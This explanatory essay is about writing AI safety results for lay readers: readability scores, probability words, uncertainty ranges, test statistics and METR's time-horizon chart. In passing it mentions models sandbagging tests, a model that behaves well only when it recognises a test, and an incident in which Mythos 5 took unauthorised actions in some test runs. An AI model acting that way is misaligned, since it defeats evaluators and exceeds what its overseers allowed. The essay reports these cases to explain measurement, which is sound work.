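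National governments then add summaries of their own. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page last updated in June 2026, reduces the international report to a few short paragraphs. It lists three kinds of harm (malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole), with an example of each, and adds that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The language is easy, but the page leaves out so much that a reader could not tell which of the harms is serious or which of the three futures is likely. The page also states that the international report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it ends by saying that developers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management. That may well be sound advice, but a hurried reader could take it for the scientists' recommendation.

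### What a readability formula measures

Organisations that want to check whether their writing is plain often use a formula. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one, the reading-ease score, in 1948:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a higher score means easier text. Scores between 60 and 70 generally count as plain English, and scores below 30 as very difficult. A technical passage that averages 30 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 16, because the formula starts at 206.835 and subtracts 30.45 points for sentence length and 160.74 for word length. Cutting the averages to 15 words and 1.5 syllables raises the score to about 65. Of the 49 points gained, 34 come from the shorter words and 15 from the shorter sentences, so shortening the sentences alone would raise the score only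 to about 31.

Brooks and her co-authors rewrote part of the model card for Meta's Llama 3.1 model for policymakers. The original calls Llama an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture" and adds that some versions had further training to match people's preferences for helpfulness and safety. The rewrite explains that the model uses mathematical functions to predict relationships between pieces of text. With syllables counted by hand and bracketed abbreviations left out, the original scores about 15 and the rewrite about 34.

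That is an improvement, but a text that scores 34 is still difficult, and readers need to know what an antecedent is. More seriously, the rewrite leaves out the point about helpfulness and safety. It mentions elsewhere that people gave feedback on a "honed" version, but not what the feedback was for, which is probably what a legislator would most want to know. The point can be made simply: "Llama 3.1 writes text by predicting the next word, over and over. Meta trained some versions further on people's judgements to make them more helpful and safer." These two sentences score just over 60, though an engineer would find them too vague.

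A poor readability score is a useful warning, but a good one proves much less, because the formula counts only words, syllables and sentences. Deleting "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning while hardly changing its score. The formula also doesn't account for whether readers know the words. "Models can sandbag when told to do so" scores 93, which is extremely easy, but readers won't understand it unless they know that sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. "Models can do badly on a test on purpose when told to do so" is far clearer but scores slightly lower, at 90.

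Short words with a technical meaning are especially risky because readers don't notice that they have misunderstood them. In one trial, the UK AI Security Institute found that people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol than people who used only the internet. In statistics, "odds" means the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, but many readers will think that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as many people. Writers can just as easily give each group's success rate as a percentage, which readers are much less likely to misread.

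In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said he thought AI systems were still weak writers because they struggled to understand where the reader is coming from. Some will dispute this about current AI, but readability formulas certainly don't take the reader into account. A formula gives a passage the same score whether the reader is a cryptographer or a retired bus driver, so writers can find out whether people understood it only by asking them.

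### How governments approve the climate panel's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, has summarised climate science for governments since 1990. Its scientists work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Each group produces a long report, a technical summary and a much shorter summary for policymakers, which is the part most people read. Governments receive a confidential draft of the short summary a few months before a final meeting, where their delegates and the scientists discuss it line by line until they agree on the text. A further summary, which combines the three groups' work, goes through the same process.

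In *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016) applied the Flesch readability formula to the summaries published between 1990 and 2014, and to coverage of them in *Nature*, *Science* and several British and American newspapers. The summaries averaged 20, which made them harder to read than every kind of coverage. Tabloid articles averaged 50, and *Nature* and *Science* scored between the summaries and the quality newspapers. This suggests that a writer can make the subject more readable without abandoning the science.

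The summaries did not get easier to read over time. The 2014 summary on limiting climate change had the lowest score in the collection, 6.7, which is about what a text averaging 30 words per sentence and two syllables per word would get. By contrast, the 1990 summary on the physical climate began with sections on what the issue was and why greenhouse gases were increasing, which scored 44 and 37. Barkemeyer and colleagues found no such introduction for lay readers in the later summaries. The science had become more complex by then, and the writers may also have assumed that their readers already knew the basics. That was probably true of delegates after more than twenty years of reports, but not of newcomers.

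Meetings full of non-scientists can make a text harder to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues compared the drafts of eight summaries with the approved versions and found that the meetings had lowered the readability score in five cases and raised it in three. Using accounts of the meetings in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, they found that the five that made the text harder were tense and the three that made it easier were cooperative. The largest fall, 5.3 points, followed a meeting that the bulletin called "arduous", on the 2014 summary about limiting climate change, which was the subject with the most direct consequences for national policy.

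If mood had nothing to do with readability, a perfect match across eight meetings would occur by chance about once in 56 times. The evidence is weaker than that, because mood is a matter of interpretation, and someone who knew the readability scores could easily read a matching mood into the accounts. But the explanation is plausible, because delegates who disagree tend to settle on a longer sentence that each side can accept.

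Katharine Mach and colleagues examined the revisions in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) and found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer. A delegate who insists on an extra example or a qualifying clause may make a sentence more accurate while lowering its readability score, because the formula does not distinguish such additions from padding. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have agreed to, which is the main benefit of the process for the panel.

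The International AI Safety Report took a different approach. Governments nominated the advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues state that the experts had full discretion over the content. No delegate could hold up a sentence for political reasons, so the writers were free to be direct. However, no government has endorsed the wording, and one that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it. Plain wording is probably worth more than government endorsement in a report meant to inform the public, though a report that had to support a treaty might need the endorsement more.

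Barkemeyer and colleagues also used software to score how optimistic each text's vocabulary was. Press coverage was more pessimistic than the summaries, especially in the tabloids, and both tabloids and quality newspapers became more pessimistic over time. The researchers treated the summaries' tone as neutral, so the comparison cannot show whether the newspapers were too gloomy or the panel too cautious. More readable texts also tended to be more pessimistic, but the correlation was weak, at −0.17. This does not mean that simplifying a summary would make it alarming, because tabloids like disaster stories as well as short sentences, and scientists can write short sentences without emphasizing disasters.

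Barkemeyer and colleagues suggested bringing professional science writers into the approval meetings to make the summaries easier to read. They also noted that the meetings are already short of time and that adding another party might only hinder them. Training the authors before they draft the summaries looks more practical. The panel already gives its authors written guidance on describing uncertainty, and the researchers proposed extending it to cover plain writing in general.

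### Cards in place of reports

Some researchers have designed a one-page summary around the reader's task instead of following the order of the full report, as summaries normally do. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) does this for impact assessments, which describe the risks and benefits of one particular use of AI. The EU's AI Act will require detailed impact assessments for high-risk uses.

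The researchers first collected 14 design patterns from earlier work, including labels modelled on those for food and energy. They then held three focus groups of four people, each with at least one AI developer, one specialist in legal compliance and one person from outside both fields. Participants listed what a card must have, should have, could have and should leave out. They also read a full report on an imaginary system that used security cameras to identify crime hotspots, and sketched their own cards. The researchers used the 12 sketches and eight requirements from these sessions to design the final card.

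The top of the card gives the system's name, its purpose and its risk level under the AI Act. The middle describes the benefits, the risks and the measures taken against them, and some technical details. The bottom lists the developer's registered office, any certificates and the channels for reporting a problem. The reporting channels are useful because system cards seldom give lay readers anything to do.

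The researchers tested the card online with 235 people. Some were developers or compliance specialists, and the rest were members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant had to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either the card or a full report. In all three groups, those with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. All three groups also preferred the card, with the public most in favour.

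This is better evidence than most designs of this kind can offer, because people often say that they like a short document, but participants here had to use what they had read. But someone can write a persuasive email after missing an important risk, so the result does not prove that participants understood the system. The card also differed from the report in length, wording, layout and use of icons, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped, or whether a well-written plain summary would have done just as well.

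The results also call for caution because all four researchers had posts at Nokia Bell Labs and were testing their own design. They recruited the first focus group members through an internal mailing list and the rest through those members' contacts, so most of the 12 were under 35 and all worked in universities or industry. The public sample was matched by age, sex and race but not by education, which probably matters more to how well someone copes with a long report. The most important limit is that the card describes a single use of a single system, whereas the general-purpose models described in system cards have too many uses for one page to cover without being vague.

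Short cards may also reduce trust. Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier work by Bracamonte and others, who showed people without technical training longer and shorter versions of a card about an AI model. People found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Developers who want to reassure people therefore have a reason to publish long documents, even if few people can understand them.

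*Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 project, addresses a different weakness. The short and long versions of a report are usually separate documents that can become inconsistent, as the layers of the Trends Report did. The project's developers reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 10 people who use or produce test results. They then built a system that collects published results, the details of each test and information about each model into one record. Readers can view that record in different modes, some for researchers and others for non-researchers. A correction to the record should therefore reach every reader, and a lay reader who doubts a claim can trace it to the evidence.

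The record also carries four signals to help readers judge a result:

| Signal | What a lay reader could ask |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat this test? |
| Completeness of documentation | Has the developer left out something I need? |
| Provenance and risk | Where did this number come from? |
| Comparability of scores | Is it fair to set these two results side by side? |

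Specialists ask these questions automatically, but lay readers seldom think of them, so putting them beside the number could help more than simplifying the number's description. The system's developers have applied it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 standard tests. These results cover less than 3% of the almost 3.7 million possible combinations of model and test. Some gaps are expected because many of the tests suit only certain models. But two models that a reader wants to compare will often have no test in common, and presenting the data differently cannot supply results that model developers never published.

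## Putting probability and uncertainty into words

One reader may take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and another a 40% chance. Researchers call such words verbal probabilities. Each stands for a range of numerical chances, and misunderstandings arise when the writer and the reader have different ranges in mind. A developer that calls a dangerous failure "unlikely" in a system card may therefore give readers the wrong idea of how likely it is, even if the sentence is easy to read.

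### The climate panel's scale

The IPCC's summaries are hard to read, but the panel does at least define its probability words. TU Delft's *Verbal Ambiguity and Numerical Uncertainty* lists seven of them:

| Term | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
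| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

The IPCC's probability ranges overlap. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, so a statement with a 95% chance of being true is both likely and very likely. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspected that most people would find this confusing, but they had no data on this.

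David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has spent years testing whether the public reads these words as the panel intends. His largest study, published with three colleagues in 2014, used 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes how almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the phrase was meant to convey, and gave the lowest and highest values it could have. One group saw the sentences as printed, along with the panel's table of definitions. The other group also saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

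In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University reported that the vast majority took "very likely", in a sentence about heatwaves and heavy rain, to mean a chance of around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that people in Budescu's research took "very likely" to mean 62% on average and "very unlikely" to mean 41%. These averages are 21 percentage points apart, while the panel intends a gap of at least 80.

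Averages probably overstate the problem a little. Nobody can answer more than 100%, so almost any misreading of "very likely" lowers the average, and some people may answer 50% when they simply don't know. But when the sentence contained only words, only 19% of people gave an estimate within the official range for "very likely", and 16% for "very unlikely". Adding the numbers roughly doubled these figures, to 37% and 32%. The gains were smaller for "likely" (from 38% to 48%) and "unlikely" (from 37% to 43%), whose ranges are more than three times as wide, so they are easier to hit.

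Putting numbers in the sentence clearly helps, but even when people saw "greater than 90%", more than six in ten gave an estimate outside that range. A table of definitions is less effective, since the group that did worse had one. This matters for AI reports because the obvious place to define such words is a glossary, which few readers will open.

Adding numbers to the words helps different kinds of reader. Budescu, Por and Broomell found in their American sample that people's politics and views on climate change affected how they read the words, but not how much the numbers helped. Translation is another source of error. According to *Lost in translation?*, Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the panel's definitions than British readers' were. In the 2014 study, adding numbers brought readings in different languages closer together.

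Budescu also wants the panel to redefine its words to match ordinary usage. He and other colleagues derived new ranges from American participants' answers and tested them on British and Australian participants. About 40% of those participants' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the panel's own. The new ranges are wider and so more likely to contain any given estimate, which makes the improvement less impressive. If the panel let "very likely" start below 90%, it would also need another way to tell readers that it was more than 90% sure.

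The panel's authors disagreed about whether to act on the 2014 study. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted one who thought the panel would do well to consider it carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because, he said, policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had seriously objected. But people who misread a word usually don't know it, so they have no reason to object.

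### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. The researchers preregistered all eight, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results.

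In the first experiment, British participants took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small probability" to mean about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then asked them to complete a sentence about a flood. When it began "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose a reason against a flood, such as the area's distance from the river, compared with 43% when it began "There is a small probability". "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "a small probability" leaves readers more open to the idea that it might.

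Participants also imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist commented on a temperature rise of 3°C. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 26% when the scientist spoke of "a small probability". One explanation is that people often say "unlikely" in conversation to contradict someone who has sounded too sure.

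A later experiment presented the forecasts as the IPCC's own and asked how many scientists out of 100 would agree with them:

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

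Replacing "unlikely" with "likely not" therefore doesn't solve the problem. Giving the numbers alone worked as well as the affirmative phrase. The wording didn't affect how concerned people felt in this experiment, but in the next one "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

These results do not show that the higher figures were more accurate. Participants had to guess the level of agreement, and in a field where scientists are divided, 42 might be closer to the truth than 59. The effect was large for a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, small for one of falling rainfall in Africa, and absent for a temperature forecast based on high greenhouse gas emissions. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that the wording matters most when people already expect the event, because a scientist who calls it "unlikely" then seems to contradict what everyone knows.

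Together, the two studies support putting the number in the same sentence as the word, and using an affirmative phrase when the evidence indicates that an event could happen. For example, "There is a small probability (5% to 10%) that the filter will miss a dangerous request" is better than "The filter is unlikely to miss a dangerous request". "Unlikely" still suits a claim that the evidence counts against, as in Juanchich and colleagues' example that today's climate change is unlikely to be natural.

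The rule has limits. Neither study tested the two pieces of advice together, both studies were about climate, and the main experiments on "unlikely" took place only in Britain. An affirmative phrase also makes an event easier to imagine, so using one for dangers but not for benefits would slant the text. Most importantly, the rule requires a defensible number, and for many AI risks nobody has one. Writing "5% to 10%" would then make a guess look like a measurement. In such cases it is more honest to describe what could happen and say that no one can yet put a probability on it.

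### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Press officers often fear that a report full of doubts will make its authors look incompetent. The evidence suggests that this depends mainly on how the authors express those doubts. It also suggests that trust in a number can change independently of trust in the people who produced it.

In a series of experiments, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared a numerical range with a vague statement. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average ratings on a seven-point scale were:

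| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the vague statement clearly lowered both kinds of trust. Across four pooled experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, but the vague statement lowered it more than three times as much. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. Whether the subject was politically sensitive also made little difference. People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less than others did, but both groups responded to the uncertainty in the same way.

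Someone who learns that a figure may be wrong by 5% should rely on it slightly less, so a small loss of trust in the number is reasonable. A vague statement such as "somewhat higher or lower" reduces trust more, which is also understandable because it gives no indication of how large the error could be.

The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some versions of the article gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had chosen to answer a survey and already thought well of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to an AI company reporting on its own product.

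Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

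A second study by Kerr and colleagues is especially relevant to AI reports, which often concern the future. The researchers showed 2,309 British adults either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Including the range did not lower trust in the forecast or in the people who made it.

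However, the range did not make people feel less certain of the forecast either, even though its highest figure was almost three times its lowest. Van der Bles and colleagues had similarly found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A range that readers barely take in is unlikely to reduce their trust much. Writers should therefore explain what the range means in practice, for example by adding that deaths might fall by a third or nearly double. Adding a single word such as "estimated" or "around" to a figure had even less effect and did not make people see it as uncertain at all.

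Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that expressing uncertainty had, on average, an effect close to zero on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies there was no clear effect. They also noted two weaknesses in the research. Most studies used fictitious situations without real communicators, and the comparisons were inconsistent, with some studies comparing a message that admitted doubt with one that claimed certainty and others comparing it with one that did not mention doubt.

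An average effect of zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. People's existing beliefs may also matter. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected that communicating uncertainty would reduce people's trust in evidence that supported their existing views. They found that the effect did depend on whether the evidence matched those views. This differs from the result for migration figures, so the question is still open.

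Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust in the longer term. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research by Batteux and colleagues in which people read about a COVID-19 vaccine and later learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Their trust in a government representative generally fell, but it fell less if the first message had admitted uncertainty. AI developers and institutes have even more to gain from admitting uncertainty than health officials do, because they often revise their findings.

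AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* presented this research to people who work on AI and advised that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary of the findings on statistics like unemployment, but none of the experiments described here used results from AI safety tests, where a range usually covers only part of what testers do not know.

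### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer asks a model 300 times for help with breaking into computers, and the model refuses every time. Reporting a failure rate of zero would overstate the result, because a model that fails rarely could also refuse all 300 requests.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, then:

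Chance of no failures in *n* tests = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of 300 clean tests is about 74% (0.999³⁰⁰) if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, about 5% if it is 1 in 100, and about 0.2% if it is 2 in 100. Statisticians usually treat a rate as incompatible with the result when that chance is below 5%. The highest rate still compatible with 300 clean tests is therefore about 1 in 100, which they call an upper bound at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately this bound, so a developer would need about 3,000 clean tests to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

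The bound means that if the model's true failure rate were above 1 in 100, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. People commonly misread it in two ways. One is to treat the bound as an estimate and say "the model fails 1% of the time." The other is to say there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 100, when that chance also depends on what else is known about the model.

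A poor way to report the result would be:

> The model passed all 300 safety tests and is very unlikely to help hackers.

This sentence has a verbal probability without a number, and readers cannot tell what the tests involved. It also moves from the requests that the developer tried to anything a hacker might try. A better version would be:

> The model refused all 300 of our requests for help with hacking. It could still agree to as many as 1 in 100 requests like these, although the true figure may be much lower. We did not test what happens when someone keeps rewording a request, and the model may behave differently outside tests.

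This wording is longer, but a journalist can quote the first two sentences without misleading anyone. The second sentence is worth including because, for a model that receives a million such requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean 10,000 failures daily.

Even the figure of 1 in 100 depends on the tests being independent. If the developer wrote 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording never changed the model's answer, the developer has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 1 in 10.

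The words "requests like these" are just as important, because a sample is evidence only about the collection it came from. If all 300 requests were short and in English, the calculation gives no limit on failures in other languages or in tasks that last for hours. Attackers also do not pick their requests at random. If a model fails on 1 wording in 1,000, it will probably pass all 300 tests, but an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of finding one that works.

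The calculation is useless if the model behaves differently when tested. If it can recognise a test and always refuses in one, the chance of 300 refusals is 100%, whether it would help one real hacker in a million or one in two. The refusals therefore give no evidence of how often the model would help real hackers, and 300,000 more tests of the same kind would give none either. Testers would need different evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use or tests that it cannot distinguish from real work.

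### Three kinds of doubt

A phrase like "there is some uncertainty around these results" can refer to sampling error, doubt about whether the test measures the risk, or disagreement among experts. Readers need to know which one is meant, because each calls for a different response.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 involved all three. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Another 43 runs would probably have produced a somewhat different count, which is sampling error. A standard calculation, treating the runs as independent, gives a range of about 11% to 35%. More runs would narrow that range.

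The institute had switched off the filters and given the model open internet access, so more runs would not have shown how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. The range of 11% to 35% does not include this uncertainty about whether the test measures the risk. The rate in ordinary use could be far below 11%. Only different tests, or evidence from ordinary use, can reduce this uncertainty.

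*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that, despite the many studies of numerical ranges, little is known about how people respond to deeper doubts that are hard to quantify. Publishing a numerical range barely reduces trust in developers and institutes, so they may be tempted to publish one and leave out the deeper doubts, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

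Experts can also agree on the count and the test conditions but disagree about what they mean. One may see the incident mainly as the result of poor supervision, as the objection to the phrase "going rogue" implied, while another may see an early sign that AI agents will be hard to control. Averaging their estimates is a bad way to report such a split. If half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other half at 50%, the average is about 25%, which nobody on the panel believes. A range of "1% to 50%" is little better, because readers may mistake it for sampling error and assume that the truth is probably near the middle. It is clearer to describe the two camps, their sizes and what evidence would change their minds.

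Admitting disagreement does seem to have a small downside. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined the results of 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised a message's credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting a lack of consensus had a negative effect of 0.12. Both effects are too small to justify hiding a real dispute, but the second gives writers a reason not to suggest one by accident, as the word "unlikely" can.

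The institute could have covered all three doubts in a short paragraph:

> Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35% under these conditions. We had turned off filters that normally limit the model, so we do not know how often this would happen in everyday use. Experts disagree about whether the main lesson is about the model or how we supervised it.

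An editor with room for only one of these doubts should usually include the one about everyday use. Most readers won't do anything differently because a figure is 11% rather than 35%, but many will assume it describes the product on their own computer.

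## Summing up results in one chart, score or grade

Many organisations reduce their findings to a single figure that people can remember, repeat and compare with last year's. But somebody has to decide which results to count and how heavily, and people who repeat the figure seldom mention these decisions. Such figures range from measurements, such as METR's chart of AI time horizons, to symbols, such as the Doomsday Clock. The letter grades that the Future of Life Institute gives AI companies fall somewhere in between.

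### How METR makes its chart

The chart is based on only a couple of hundred software tasks, but it has probably had more influence than any other picture of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that Wall Street investors study it intensely, and that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Their average time is the task's "length", which therefore measures how hard the task is for people.

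An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a smooth curve, called a logistic curve, to the pattern. One way to write it is:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon.

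Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was 27 minutes. Those two points fix the curve, with *b* at about 0.58. The formula gives the model a chance of success that falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 72% on a one-hour task to 40% on a task twice as long as its horizon and 28% on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

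METR estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and results and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.5, the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the version people usually see, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount, so a straight line means steady doubling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the chart, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

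### Common misreadings

The most common error is to read METR's measure of task difficulty as a measure of how long AI systems can work. *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, told readers that METR tracks how long AI systems can work before they make mistakes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person five hours.

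Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. As in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the doubling is in the length of tasks AI can complete. Success on any given task rises much more slowly. If Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and the curve of success rate against task length kept its shape, its success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes would rise from 50% to 60%.

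Headline writers also tend to omit the 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) goes on to explain that models still lack judgement, but the headline leaves out the fact that the measure allows for failure half the time. Even readers who know about the 50% may assume the model has an even chance of success on every task. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would find that pattern easier to plan around than even odds on every task, provided the employer could tell in advance which group each task belonged to.

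Many people also misread a horizon of eight hours as a sign that AI can do a day's work in any job. Part of the mistake is applying a result about software to all tasks, as in section one's example. METR's timings also come from people who are new to the task, such as a freelance contractor on the first day, and an employee who already knows the project would often be much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no computer can score. Finally, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task.

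### What METR concedes and what critics add

In January 2026, METR published a list of the chart's limitations, written by one of its main authors, who thought many people overstated the chart's precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. The author did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, though companies compete over such margins and newspapers report them.

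Much of the list concerns the tasks. Horizons for using a computer by sight, clicking through windows, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Developers also train their models heavily on work that a computer can score, and METR tests the same kind of work, so the results may overstate the models' abilities. Measuring how long the tasks take people required judgement too. METR uses a type of average that gives less weight to very slow attempts, and an ordinary average would have made the estimated times about 25% longer.

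The author also warned against using the horizon to decide what to delegate. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each length range, almost all free of faults. The author still defended the long-run trend. A model's horizon may be wrong by a factor of two, but horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019, so errors of that size hardly affect the slope.

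The sharpest outside criticism uses evidence that did not exist when METR began, the success rates that OpenAI and Google now publish for their agents on the companies' own research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam did not accuse METR of bad faith, and noted that METR had long expected a gap because an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

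The gap looks smaller at the 50% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. These results imply a horizon of between two and three hours on real work, compared with the 27 hours METR reported in November for its own tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but METR's caveat about experts could explain much of a gap that size. OpenAI's average also combines very different results, such as 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

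Naam's argument is therefore strong against treating a horizon as the length of job people can give an AI at work. It is a weaker argument against the claim that AI is improving fast, because the success rate of OpenAI's models on those tasks doubled in seven months.

### The November 2026 figures

By spring, METR was running out of hard tasks for the chart. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published results on harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about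 every 3.6 months.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, but the 27-hour figure does not include those results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

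Readers can turn a doubling time into yearly growth with one line of arithmetic:

Growth in a year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

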